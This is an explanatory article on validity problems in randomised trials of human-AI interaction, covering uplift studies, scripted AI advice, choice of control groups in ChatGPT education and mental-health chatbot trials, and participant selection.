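# Construct and measurement validity in randomised trials of human-AI interaction

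## What these trials estimate and how they can mislead

A randomised trial of human-AI interaction randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and then compares the two groups. Such trials became the standard way to find out whether a treatment works in medicine, and economists and other social scientists later adopted them. Researchers applied them to AI because most AI tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which developers compare systems, and a benchmark score reveals little about how a system affects the person using it. This gap matters more now that evaluations are subject to legal requirements. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points to the European Union's AI Act, which makes evaluations of the most advanced models compulsory, and to laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

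These trials fall into three groups. In the first, the AI helps with a task such as writing software, planning a laboratory procedure or analysing a legal problem, and researchers compare how well people do with and without it. These are called human uplift studies, a name that Paskov and colleagues consider a misnomer because some of the trials find no improvement. In the second, the AI advises someone, such as a doctor or a loan officer, who then makes the decision. Researchers measure whether people trust the advice and whether they follow it when they should. The third group studies how AI influences people. Participants talk with a chatbot for ten minutes or for several weeks, and researchers look for changes in their political views, mood or loneliness.

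### What the lottery makes possible

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps pupils with fractions. Each pupil has two possible scores on the end-of-term exercise. Y(1) is the score she would get after practising with the chatbot, and Y(0) is the score she would get after practising with a textbook. The chatbot's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). The standard textbook on experiments in the social sciences, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), defines an effect the same way, as what happened to people minus what would have happened to the same people otherwise.

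Nobody can observe that difference. A pupil who practised with the chatbot cannot also not have practised with it. Testing her before and after does not get round the difficulty, because by the second test she is older, more practised and perhaps more bored, and Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, go so far as to count the same person at two times as two different units. What a trial can recover is an average over many people. Four imaginary pupils are enough to show how:

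| Pupil | Y(0), textbook | Y(1), chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| D | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Average | 57.5 | 62.5 | +5 |

The researchers don't see this whole table, only one score per pupil. If they randomly assign two of the four pupils to the chatbot, there are six possible draws. The chatbot group beats the textbook group by 27.5 points if the draw picks A and C, and loses by 17.5 if it picks B and D. The other four draws give differences of 0, −2.5, 12.5 and 10. The average over all six draws is exactly 5, the true average effect. The procedure is therefore unbiased, though a single draw among four pupils can be far from the true effect. With hundreds of pupils, draws that far off become rare.

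The target is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over everyone in the trial. The estimate is the average observed score in the chatbot group minus the average observed score in the textbook group. *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* lists the assumptions needed to use this estimate for the target. The lottery secures the most important one. Because assignment does not depend on a pupil's ability or motivation, the chatbot group gives a fair sample of everyone's Y(1), and the textbook group a fair sample of everyone's Y(0), apart from chance differences. This would fail if pupils chose their own group. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* gives motivation as an example, since keen people may be more likely both to choose the treatment and to do well regardless of it.

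The trial estimates only the average effect, so a result of "+5 points" does not show that the chatbot makes pupil C do worse.

The estimate also depends on two assumptions that random assignment cannot guarantee, which Imbens and Rubin together call the "stable unit treatment value assumption". One is that the treatment has no hidden versions. In their example, if some aspirin tablets are old and weak, the word "aspirin" covers two treatments, and Y(1) no longer has a single value for each person. The same problem arises when a provider updates a chatbot halfway through the term. Researchers can sometimes solve it by redefining the treatment, for instance as "access to whatever version the company was running that week", but they have then estimated the effect of that access rather than the effect of the model they set out to study.

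The other assumption is that one person's assignment does not change another person's outcome. Agricultural researchers used to leave unfertilised strips between their plots so that fertiliser would not leach from one to the next. People are harder to keep separate. Imbens and Rubin recall early trials of AIDS drugs in which patients shared their pills in the hope of avoiding a placebo. Similarly, if a pupil passes on the chatbot's explanation to a classmate in the textbook group and raises that classmate's score, the trial understates the chatbot's effect.

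Y(0) also needs a precise definition, since "without the chatbot" describes no particular activity. Imbens and Rubin give the example of someone who got a good job because she went to college. The effect of college depends on what she would have done instead, such as joining the army or an artists' colony. Likewise, a textbook, a search engine and a human tutor would each give a different value of Y(0), and so a different answer to whether the chatbot helps.

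### What a score stands for

So far the exercise score has been the outcome of interest, but researchers usually care about something they cannot observe directly, such as skill, trust, persuasion or loneliness. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave these the name still used, constructs. A construct is an attribute that a researcher supposes people have and reveal in how they perform on a test. Its operationalisation is the concrete procedure that stands in for it, such as an exercise, a questionnaire or a count of clicks. An operationalisation can fail to match its construct even in simple cases. A researcher may measure an animal's hunger by the hours since it was last fed, but Cronbach and Meehl note that someone who defines hunger as the body's need for food will not accept this measure, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

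Showing that a measure captures its construct takes several kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) That correlation is enough if X is only used to predict sweaty palms. It doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. So they add that X also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think under electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X is nearly unrelated to social class and career aims, whereas a measure of ambition should be related to both. No single figure is conclusive, but the anxiety interpretation becomes credible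 as the evidence rules out rival explanations.

Four years later Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too much. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to measure several constructs, each by several methods, and to put all the correlations in one grid, because a shared method can by itself make measures agree. In one of their examples, from a study published in 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another,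 apparently because they reflected a general impression of each child. But their ratings of a trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the word-association scores for the same trait.

Taken alone, the ratings looked good, with reliabilities from 0.74 to 0.89. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not random error. If scores on the fractions exercise have a variance of 400, and 80 of that comes from lucky guesses and off days, the reliability is (400 − 80) / 400, or 0.80. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, defining reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure something and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Random error blurs the comparison between groups, but more participants can make up for it. If a measure captures the wrong thing, a larger trial only estimates the wrong thing more precisely.

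### Four ways to be wrong about one result

In the invented trial, the lottery puts 60 pupils in the chatbot group and 60 in the textbook group. At the end of term everyone does the fractions exercise, but the chatbot group does it with the chatbot still open. That group averages 74 points, and the textbook group averages 66. The researchers report in a paper that pupils who practised with the chatbot "learned more".

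We can ask four separate questions about that sentence, all taken from a chapter of the same textbook, *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002). The chapter uses "validity" to mean the approximate truth of an inference. Strictly speaking, then, it is the particular conclusions drawn from a trial that are more or less valid, and randomisation does not make the trial itself valid.

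Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome are associated, and how strongly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 8-point difference runs from about 1 to 15. The chatbot group probably did do better, by an amount that could be trivial or large. This calculation assumes that pupils' scores are independent. If the lottery had drawn whole classes instead of pupils, the interval would be too narrow, because children in the same class resemble each other. Shadish and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes false findings far more common.

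Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. The lottery removes most of the doubt about this, since it rules out the possibility that abler pupils chose the chatbot. According to Shadish and colleagues, only two causal problems remain after random assignment. One is unequal dropout. If a dozen struggling pupils in the chatbot group stay at home on the day of the exercise, that group's average rises even if the chatbot has no effect. The other is testing the groups differently, which the invented trial does, because only one group has a chatbot during the exercise.

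Whether that invalidates the causal claim depends on how the researchers define the treatment. If the treatment is practising with a chatbot, then having one open during the exercise is a second difference between the groups, and nobody can tell which difference produced the 8 points. If the treatment is having a chatbot throughout, including during the exercise, the causal claim survives. Shadish and colleagues favour this second reading because they argue that a trial always tests a whole package. For example, a patient randomly assigned to psychotherapy gets the conversations but also sees the framed diplomas on the wall.

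If the result is taken to show that the pupils learned more, the trial has found a real effect but the researchers have given it the wrong name. This is a failure of construct validity, which concerns whether the people, settings, treatments and measures in a study represent the constructs in its conclusion. "Learned" refers to knowledge the pupil keeps afterwards. The exercise measured what a pupil and a chatbot can do together, so a pupil who typed in every question and copied out the answers would have scored very well. High reliability would not solve this problem, since a second exercise with the chatbot open would probably rank the pupils in much the same order. Agreement with a written test taken a week later without a chatbot would be convergent evidence that the exercise measured learning. If the scores instead followed skill at prompting more closely than knowledge of fractions,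 the exercise would lack discriminant validity. The written test could show that the chatbot group learned more, less or the same amount, and the published result is compatible with all three.

Validity is a property of the inference, so rewording the conclusion would help a good deal. The same data support the conclusion "Pupils scored higher on fractions exercises while they had a chatbot" reasonably well.

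External validity is about whether the effect holds elsewhere, such as for younger pupils, for essay writing, for a different chatbot or for next year's pupils, who may have used chatbots since primary school. It is easily confused with construct validity, which is about whether the trial measures what it is meant to measure. Repeating the flawed exercise in twenty countries would provide good evidence of how widely the 8-point effect holds, but no evidence about learning.

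Researchers cannot maximise all four kinds of validity at once. Shadish and colleagues note that random assignment often improves internal validity but reduces external validity, and that standardising a treatment makes it clearer what the treatment was but makes it less like anything people meet in practice. Researchers in different disciplines are also trained to notice different problems. Paskov and colleagues observe that economists kept the terms internal and external validity but largely dropped construct validity. The pupil trial shows why this omission matters, since its worst mistake concerns construct validity.

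### What people who run these trials report

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research organisation, or at universities, gives the best account of how often such worries come up in practice. Published trials often leave out the details needed to judge them, so the team interviewed people who had run them. They found their first contacts through published uplift studies of language models and asked each contact to suggest others. Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 agreed to be interviewed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted between 30 and 70 minutes each. Most of the interviewees had worked on a single uplift study.

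The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six studies dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to assess whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm. Nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons, and interviews are almost the only way for outsiders to learn from such work. Sample sizes ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000 participants.

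The team identified nine methodological challenges in the transcripts and sorted them in two ways. The first was by validity type. Three challenges threaten construct validity, four internal validity and five external validity, with three counted under two types. The second was by how specific each challenge is to language models. Four are familiar from older trials, and the usual remedies still largely work. Another four have precedents, but the usual remedies fall short. The team classified only one, the tendency of the AI system itself to change during the trial, as native to language models.

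Paskov and colleagues left statistical conclusion validity off the list because their interviewees raised problems with defining, identifying and generalising effects, not with estimating them. But the sample sizes give some reason for concern. A trial that splits 110 people evenly has the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about half a standard deviation or larger, which is bigger than the difference in the pupil trial.

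The study has other limits. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, 13 were men, and only one came from an AI company, although the team tried repeatedly to recruit more. Companies run some of the trials that matter most for decisions about releasing a model, so the near-absence of company interviewees is a serious gap. Paskov and colleagues describe the two sortings as structured judgement, not objective classification. Interviews can establish that experienced people have run into a problem, but not how often it has distorted a result or by how much.

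These nine complaints come from people who run randomised trials. They concern which AI people received and what it was compared with, who took part, what the researchers measured and how much of it they disclosed. None is an objection to random assignment, and a study without it would keep most of these problems and add self-selection. Paskov and colleagues regard uplift studies as rigorous causal evidence that benchmarks cannot supply, and they want policy to rest on several trials with complementary designs instead of one.

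## What the AI group receives and what it is compared with

Whether a chatbot helps depends as much on what the AI group receives as on what the control group does instead, so researchers need to define both. Many papers give little more than a product name for the AI group and a label such as "traditional instruction" for the control group.

### What a model name leaves out

A trial of ChatGPT tests a particular version of a language model together with everything the company has put around it. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see), safety filters that block some requests, tools that let the model search the web or run code, and the interface. The trial also tests any training that researchers give participants before they start.

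Much of what the AI group receives can lie outside the language model, as it does in Limbic Care, an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software between the user and the model that checks messages for signs of a crisis, adjusts the prompts and screens the replies. When a user asks for therapeutic information, the app fetches it from a vetted library instead of letting the model write it. The app also gives users a to-do list and tracks their progress. A trial of Limbic Care can therefore show whether the app works, but not how good the underlying model is at therapy.

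Participants can also use the same product for quite different tasks. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on ChatGPT and learning. Students used it to correct grammar in some experiments, to restructure essays in others, and as a personal tutor in others. The review cites a 2024 study by Lehman and colleagues in which students learned less when they asked the system for solutions than when they asked for explanations. Two trials could use identical software and get opposite results because researchers told students to ask for explanations in only one of them.

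In safety tests the filters are often the part of the bundle that matters most. Suppose people with an AI do no better than the control group at planning something dangerous, and the AI refused half of their requests. The model may lack the knowledge, or the filters may have withheld it. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and only the first is reassuring if someone later finds a way round the filters. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test and the techniques they used to get the model's best performance. Their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities and was written mainly for benchmarks, but readers of a trial need the same details.

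### When the provider changes the bundle

Researchers who study a commercial chatbot usually depend on a company that keeps changing it. This threatens intervention fidelity, meaning that participants may not receive the AI system that the study design specified. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study with publicly available models. At first the models could run code and install software tools, but then a model with the same name began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Other interviewees also found it hard to know which version their participants were using.

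How much a change to the AI during a trial distorts the results depends on which participants get it. Suppose the original version raises scores by 10 points and an updated version, which refuses more requests, raises them by only 2. If the update reaches everyone at once, when half of the participants have done the task, the trial will show an average effect of about 6 points. The comparison is still fair if the control group did the task over the same weeks. But as with the chatbot updated in the middle of term, the 6 points are the effect of access to the service, not of either version, and they are three times the effect of the updated version.

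A change that reaches some participants before others is worse. Suppose the same researchers compare two AI groups and give only one of them an hour of training in writing prompts. The training makes no difference, but the trained group happens to work on accounts that get the update first, so it gains 2 points over the control group while the untrained group gains 10. The researchers will wrongly conclude that training reduces the gain by 8 points. Paskov and colleagues likewise say that a uniform change can leave internal validity intact while altering what the study estimates, but that having different versions in use at the same time threatens internal validity.

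Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked one group to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the free version started each user on GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini once the user reached a message limit. The people who talked most therefore got the largest share of the weaker model, which would make it much harder to tell from these data whether longer conversations help more. Comparing the whole group with the control group still gives a fair estimate of the effect of free ChatGPT at the time.

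The obvious remedy is to freeze the system. Interviewees suggested that providers could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, or give researchers access to a stored copy in a secure environment. All of these measures need the provider's cooperation. Without it, researchers can keep the task short, since an update is less likely during an afternoon in a laboratory than during a three-month field study. They can also record dates and versions, and spread both groups evenly across the study period. One drawback of freezing is that the version tested may no longer be available by the time a long trial is published.

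### Advice that researchers write themselves

In many experiments on AI advice, researchers write the recommendations themselves and tell participants that an AI system produced them. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft essay critical of the practice, describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). Participants saw a picture of a meal and decided which ingredient to replace to make it low in carbohydrates. The simulated AI correctly recognised the ingredient with the most effect on carbohydrates 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues said they did not train a real model because they wanted to control which kinds of errors the AI made and how often.

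Scripted advice lets researchers choose at random which cases contain a mistake. A good system might be wrong in three cases out of a hundred, which is too few to study how people respond to bad advice, and its mistakes might all fall on the hardest cases. If people do worse on the randomly chosen cases, the cause is the advice rather than the difficulty of the cases. Researchers can also show two groups the same advice with different explanations and see which group catches more mistakes.

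Scripted advice is a poor way to find out whether AI improves decisions, because the researchers choose how often the advice is correct, and that determines much of the result. Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right. With advice, they get 90% right when the advice is correct and 40% right when it is wrong. If the script is correct 75% of the time, their overall score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5%, an improvement of 7.5 points. A script that is correct 95% of the time would give 87.5%, while one that is correct half the time would give 65%, 5 points worse than working alone. This example assumes that people respond to advice in the same way however accurate it is. In practice they would probably adjust, which makes it even riskier to apply a result from one error rate to another.

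Participants also need to believe that the advice comes from an AI, since their expectations of an AI can change how they treat the advice. Collins suspects that many participants over the past decade did not believe this, though the essay offers no data. Some experiments also misstate the system's accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that a model was 85% accurate when its accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on its test data. They chose the practice cases so that the model was right in 85% of them, and argued that such gaps arise in real life when a system is used on unfamiliar data. But there were only 15 practice cases, and even an unselected sample with 12 correct answers out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Participants who followed the model too often had good reason to, because the researchers had told them it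 was 85% accurate. The result is better evidence about how people treat a published accuracy figure than about how well they judge an AI.

Studies of this kind can use real AI systems. Collins praises Lai and colleagues (2022), who trained a model to classify online comments and highlight the words behind each classification. Language models have made it easier to use a real AI, but researchers who use one have to accept whatever mistakes it makes.

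### What the other group gets

Suppose people using a new chatbot average 70 points on a legal research task. The researchers could give the control group any of four things:

| Control group has | Control score | Effect of the chatbot | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 50 | +20 | The total effect of the chatbot |
| Internet search | 60 | +10 | The gain over tools people already use |
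| Last year's chatbot | 67 | +3 | The gain from one more model generation |
| An experienced lawyer to consult | 72 | −2 | The loss if the chatbot replaces the lawyer |

All four effects are correct and come from the same chatbot and the same 70 points. If one trial had included all these groups, we could also break the total down by subtraction. Search adds 10 points to having nothing, last year's chatbot adds another 7, and the new one adds 3 more. We cannot safely do this across separate trials, because they differ in their participants, tasks and marking.

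The comparison researchers need depends on the decision. A company that already pays for last year's chatbot should care about the 3 points. A regulator who wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do needs the 20 points, or at least the 10. The definition of a human uplift study that McCaslin and colleagues quote fits the regulator's question, since it compares AI with "status quo tools" such as internet search. The laboratory biology trial described later also had an internet-only control.

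Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. If five annual trials each show a 3-point gain, each result may attract little notice, although people can now do 15 points better than at the start. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which belongs to one study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing effects across studies or over time. A trial can use last year's model as its control and still report how far both models are from a fixed baseline. Interviewees also wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and to agree on standard controls for common settings such as academic research.

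A control group told to search the web may now read AI output without breaking any rule, because Google has put AI-written summaries above many of its search results since 2024. If the summaries lift the control score in the table from 60 to 66, the chatbot's effect falls from +10 to +4, although the chatbot is as good as before. Researchers who block the summaries get a steadier baseline for comparison with older trials, but they compare the chatbot with a kind of search that is becoming less common. If they leave the summaries on, they learn what the chatbot adds to current tools. The same problem arose earlier in programming trials. As one interviewee pointed out, programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the control group always has some technology.

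In medicine, the choice of control also determines whether a trial tests AI as an aid to doctors or as a replacement for them. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials. Of these, 58 compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, 20 compared an AI system with routine care, and eight compared an AI alone with a clinician. The review reports a favourable main result in 81% of the trials, but the standard for a favourable result varied. Three of the six successes for AI working alone came from trials that set out to show only that the AI was not meaningfully worse than the clinician. That result may be enough to justify using AI as a cheap replacement for a clinician, but it would be disappointing for a tool meant to help one.

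Trying to make the control group's experience resemble the AI group's can backfire. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) discusses a trial by Wang and colleagues (2020) of software that spots possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Wang and colleagues worried that doctors who knew they had AI help might relax, or try harder out of rivalry with the machine. So they gave the control group a sham system, which drew alert boxes around bubbles, faeces and undigested debris. In both groups, a senior colleague watched the alerts on a second monitor and pointed them out to the doctor with a laser pointer.

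Genin and Grote object that this compares the AI with "algorithmic sabotage". The control doctors faced misleading alerts that ordinary colonoscopies don't include, so the trial probably exaggerates how much the AI helps. They suggest that a human expert in another room could produce the control group's alerts, so that doctors would not know whether a person or a machine was helping them. That would compare AI help with human help. The trial would need a third group of patients, whose doctors get no alerts, to test whether the AI is better than no help.

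### The dispute over ChatGPT and learning

Education researchers have argued about controls most openly, because two prominent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reported very large benefits from ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues (2025) combined 62 experiments and found an overall effect of 0.70 standard deviations. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 and found an effect of 0.87 on learning performance. In the fractions trial, where scores had a standard deviation of 20, these effects would be gains of 14 and 17 points. Lawson and colleagues point out that effects this large would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are built only to teach.

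Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, argued that nobody could yet credit these gains to ChatGPT. They set three minimum requirements: a precise description of what the ChatGPT group did, an equally clear description of what the control group did, and an outcome that validly indicates learning. They checked some of the experiments that Deng and colleagues had pooled and found that only a small minority met all three. In their view, the pooled figures could be too high or too low.

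The journal retracted the Wang and Fan paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies that reduced the editor's confidence in its analyses and conclusions. The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes the retraction as a sign that research quality varies enormously. The retraction does not discredit the underlying experiments, and Lawson and colleagues examined those from both meta-analyses. Two people independently coded whether the ChatGPT and control groups in each comparison had the same teaching methods, the same amount of practice with the kind of test used at the end, and the same study time.

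The standard for teaching methods was lenient. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, the control group only had to receive feedback of some kind. One study that passed had students discuss an image-processing technique with either ChatGPT or a trained teacher. A study would fail if one group could use ChatGPT to look things up while the other had to solve the problems with no help, because the benefit might come from having any help at all.

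| Result of the coding | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods matched | 11 | 4 |
| Teaching methods not matched | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information on methods | 33 | 25 |
| Clearly matched on all three features | 6 | 3 |
| No known mismatch, if missing information is excused | 43 | 29 |

The two columns overlap, since 31 of the articles appear in both meta-analyses. The last two rows differ strikingly. The coders found a definite mismatch in only 20 of the 63 studies, and the published articles leave out too much to judge another 37, so the figure of 6 out of 63 doesn't prove that nearly all these studies had unfair controls. Authors were particularly careless in describing the control group. In the Deng set, they gave no real description of it in 20 comparisons, compared with nine for the ChatGPT group.

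Where the teaching methods did differ, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of 19 cases in one set and 16 of 17 in the other. Students in seven comparisons from the Deng set and eight from the Wang and Fan set also still had ChatGPT during the final test, the same flaw as in the fractions trial. The pooled effects therefore probably overestimate what ChatGPT itself contributes to learning, by an unknown amount.

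It is harder to show that poor controls produced the positive results. In the Deng set, ChatGPT students did significantly better on a proper test of learning in 27 comparisons. Of these, one had clearly matched groups, 11 were mismatched and 15 were unclear. Among the nine comparisons with no significant difference, none was clearly matched, two were mismatched and seven were unclear. Mismatches were more common among the positive results, at 41% against 22%, but the second figure is based on only two cases out of nine, far too few to support a conclusion. The coding also required judgement. The coders agreed only 60% of the time in an early round, and 83% after revising the categories. One category they dropped was whether both groups studied the same content, so the audit missed any mismatch in content.

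A much older argument underlies this. Clark claimed in 1983 that teaching media do not affect learning, and that the apparent benefits of a new medium come from better teaching methods that researchers introduce along with it. Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium's capacities can make some methods work better. Many studies of virtual reality also failed to separate the effect of the medium from that of the teaching. In an earlier review by Lawson and colleagues, only 26% of comparisons adequately controlled both methods and content.

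### Chatbots against waiting lists

Mental-health trials often have clear controls, but these are so weak that a positive result leaves many explanations open. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned some to use Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019, and the others to a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

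People on a waiting list have no one new to talk to. They also know that their treatment has not started, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get it soon. Any of this could widen the gap between the groups, whether or not Therabot's therapeutic techniques work. The trial supports the conclusion that Therabot is better than waiting. The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* quotes Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory built Therabot, as calling the results "comparable" to those of people with access to gold-standard cognitive therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on other trials with other patients, and random assignment does not make it fair. Heinz was more cautious in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), saying that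 no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

In the first trial of a mental-health chatbot, the control group received only information rather than being put on a waiting list. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that students in the other group used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Their depression scores fell further than the control group's, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

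The trial by Kuta shows most directly what a second control group can add. It randomly assigned people to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks, and analysed 147 of them. On the main depression questionnaire, ChatMind did better than no intervention by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT did better by 0.44. The two chatbots differed by 0.03. Without the ChatGPT group, the trial would have looked like a success for an app built around a specific kind of therapy. The ChatGPT result suggests that people may get much the same benefit from talking regularly to any capable chatbot, or from feeling that they are doing something about their problems.

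This evidence is only suggestive. Kuta planned the sample to detect only a very large effect, of 1.24 standard deviations. Judging by the group sizes, the difference between the chatbots has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 in either direction, so either could still have a worthwhile advantage. The advantage over no intervention is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant on one depression scale but not on a second, and not for anxiety or wellbeing. People also used the two chatbots differently, with 62% of the ChatGPT group completing all nine sessions compared with 39% of the therapy chatbot group.

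McFadyen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Limbic Care, chose a more demanding control. They gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either the app or a digital workbook with the same therapy curriculum. Over six weeks, the app group opened its material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Symptoms of anxiety and depression improved by similar amounts in both groups. The shared curriculum makes this a much better test of what the AI adds than a comparison with a waiting list would be, although the app also tracked users' progress and the workbook didn't. But the trial cannot show that either product works, because people who join a study when they feel bad often feel better six weeks later anyway, and there was no untreated group for comparison.

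Meta-analyses tend to combine trials that differ in these ways. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, pools 17 comparisons between chatbots and "various control conditions" and finds that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations. About 81% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Differences in the controls and in the chatbots could both be causes.

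Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so the next chatbot could do serious harm or be very effective. They labelled each control as active, such as reading material or routine care, or passive, such as a waiting list, and left out trials in which the control group also had a chatbot. That makes sense for estimating the effect of chatbots in general, but a clinic cannot use the average to decide whether a specialised therapy chatbot is worth buying when ChatGPT is free.

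### When a crude control is good enough

It is reasonable to compare an untested chatbot with a waiting list first, to find out whether it has any effect. Such a trial is also far cheaper because it needs fewer people. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations requires about 70 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.10 over a good alternative requires about 1,600 per group. If the chatbot does no better than a waiting list, there is little reason to compare it with a therapist. Similar reasoning applies to uplift. Internet search seldom makes people worse at a task, so an AI that adds only 3 points over having no tools is unlikely to add 10 over having a search engine.

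For some policy decisions, a crude control such as no treatment is the real alternative. Kuta cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits for services average more than three months. A health service deciding what to offer people in the queue needs to know whether a chatbot is better than waiting. But Kuta had to tell the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, and as more people turn to ChatGPT on their own, "no treatment" will describe fewer of those waiting.

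A similar defence applies in schools. Lawson and colleagues accept comparisons between whole teaching packages as long as the researchers credit the result to the package and not to ChatGPT alone. They also concede that matching study time can hide a possible advantage of ChatGPT, since students may learn the same material faster with it. One could also argue that if a school cannot afford to have a teacher comment on every draft, a control group that gets such comments doesn't represent the school's current practice. The head teacher has to choose between homework with ChatGPT and homework as it is now, and a trial of those two options would help her decide. To find out whether a printed answer sheet would have worked just as well, the trial would need a third group.

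## Who takes part, what they expect and whether they keep to their group

A trial with a well-chosen control condition can still give misleading results because of who takes part and how they behave. Researchers may recruit people who differ from those they want to study. Some of the people they want to study may refuse to join because they might have to work without AI, and others may join, be assigned to the control group and use AI anyway. Nearly all participants also know which group they are in, which can change how hard they try and how they rate their own work.

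### Stand-ins for the people who matter

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with people who never took part. Experiments on medical advice often use students or crowd workers (people paid small amounts for short online jobs) because doctors are busy and expensive. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recruited law students for a study of AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Such a trial can fairly estimate how AI affects law students' work, but the effect on lawyers could be larger or smaller. A lawyer might spot an invented precedent that a student would copy, but might also gain less from explanations of things she already knows.

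Researchers running safety trials cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, who have different motives and constraints. A student on a flat fee may give up after the chatbot's third refusal, while someone determined to do harm might spend a week looking for a way around it. An average can also hide a large gain by a few participants. If one participant in fifty gains 50 points and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is one point, even though that participant may be the kind the trial was meant to find.

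The average benefit also depends on how skilled participants are at using AI. If novices gain 2 points from a chatbot and skilled users gain 12, the average gain will be 4 points in a trial where 80% of participants are novices, but 10 points in a population where only 20% are. Researchers who measured skill beforehand can estimate the two gains separately and reweight them to match the population they care about. But reweighting needs at least some participants who resemble that population, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much a chatbot would help terrorists from a trial of students.

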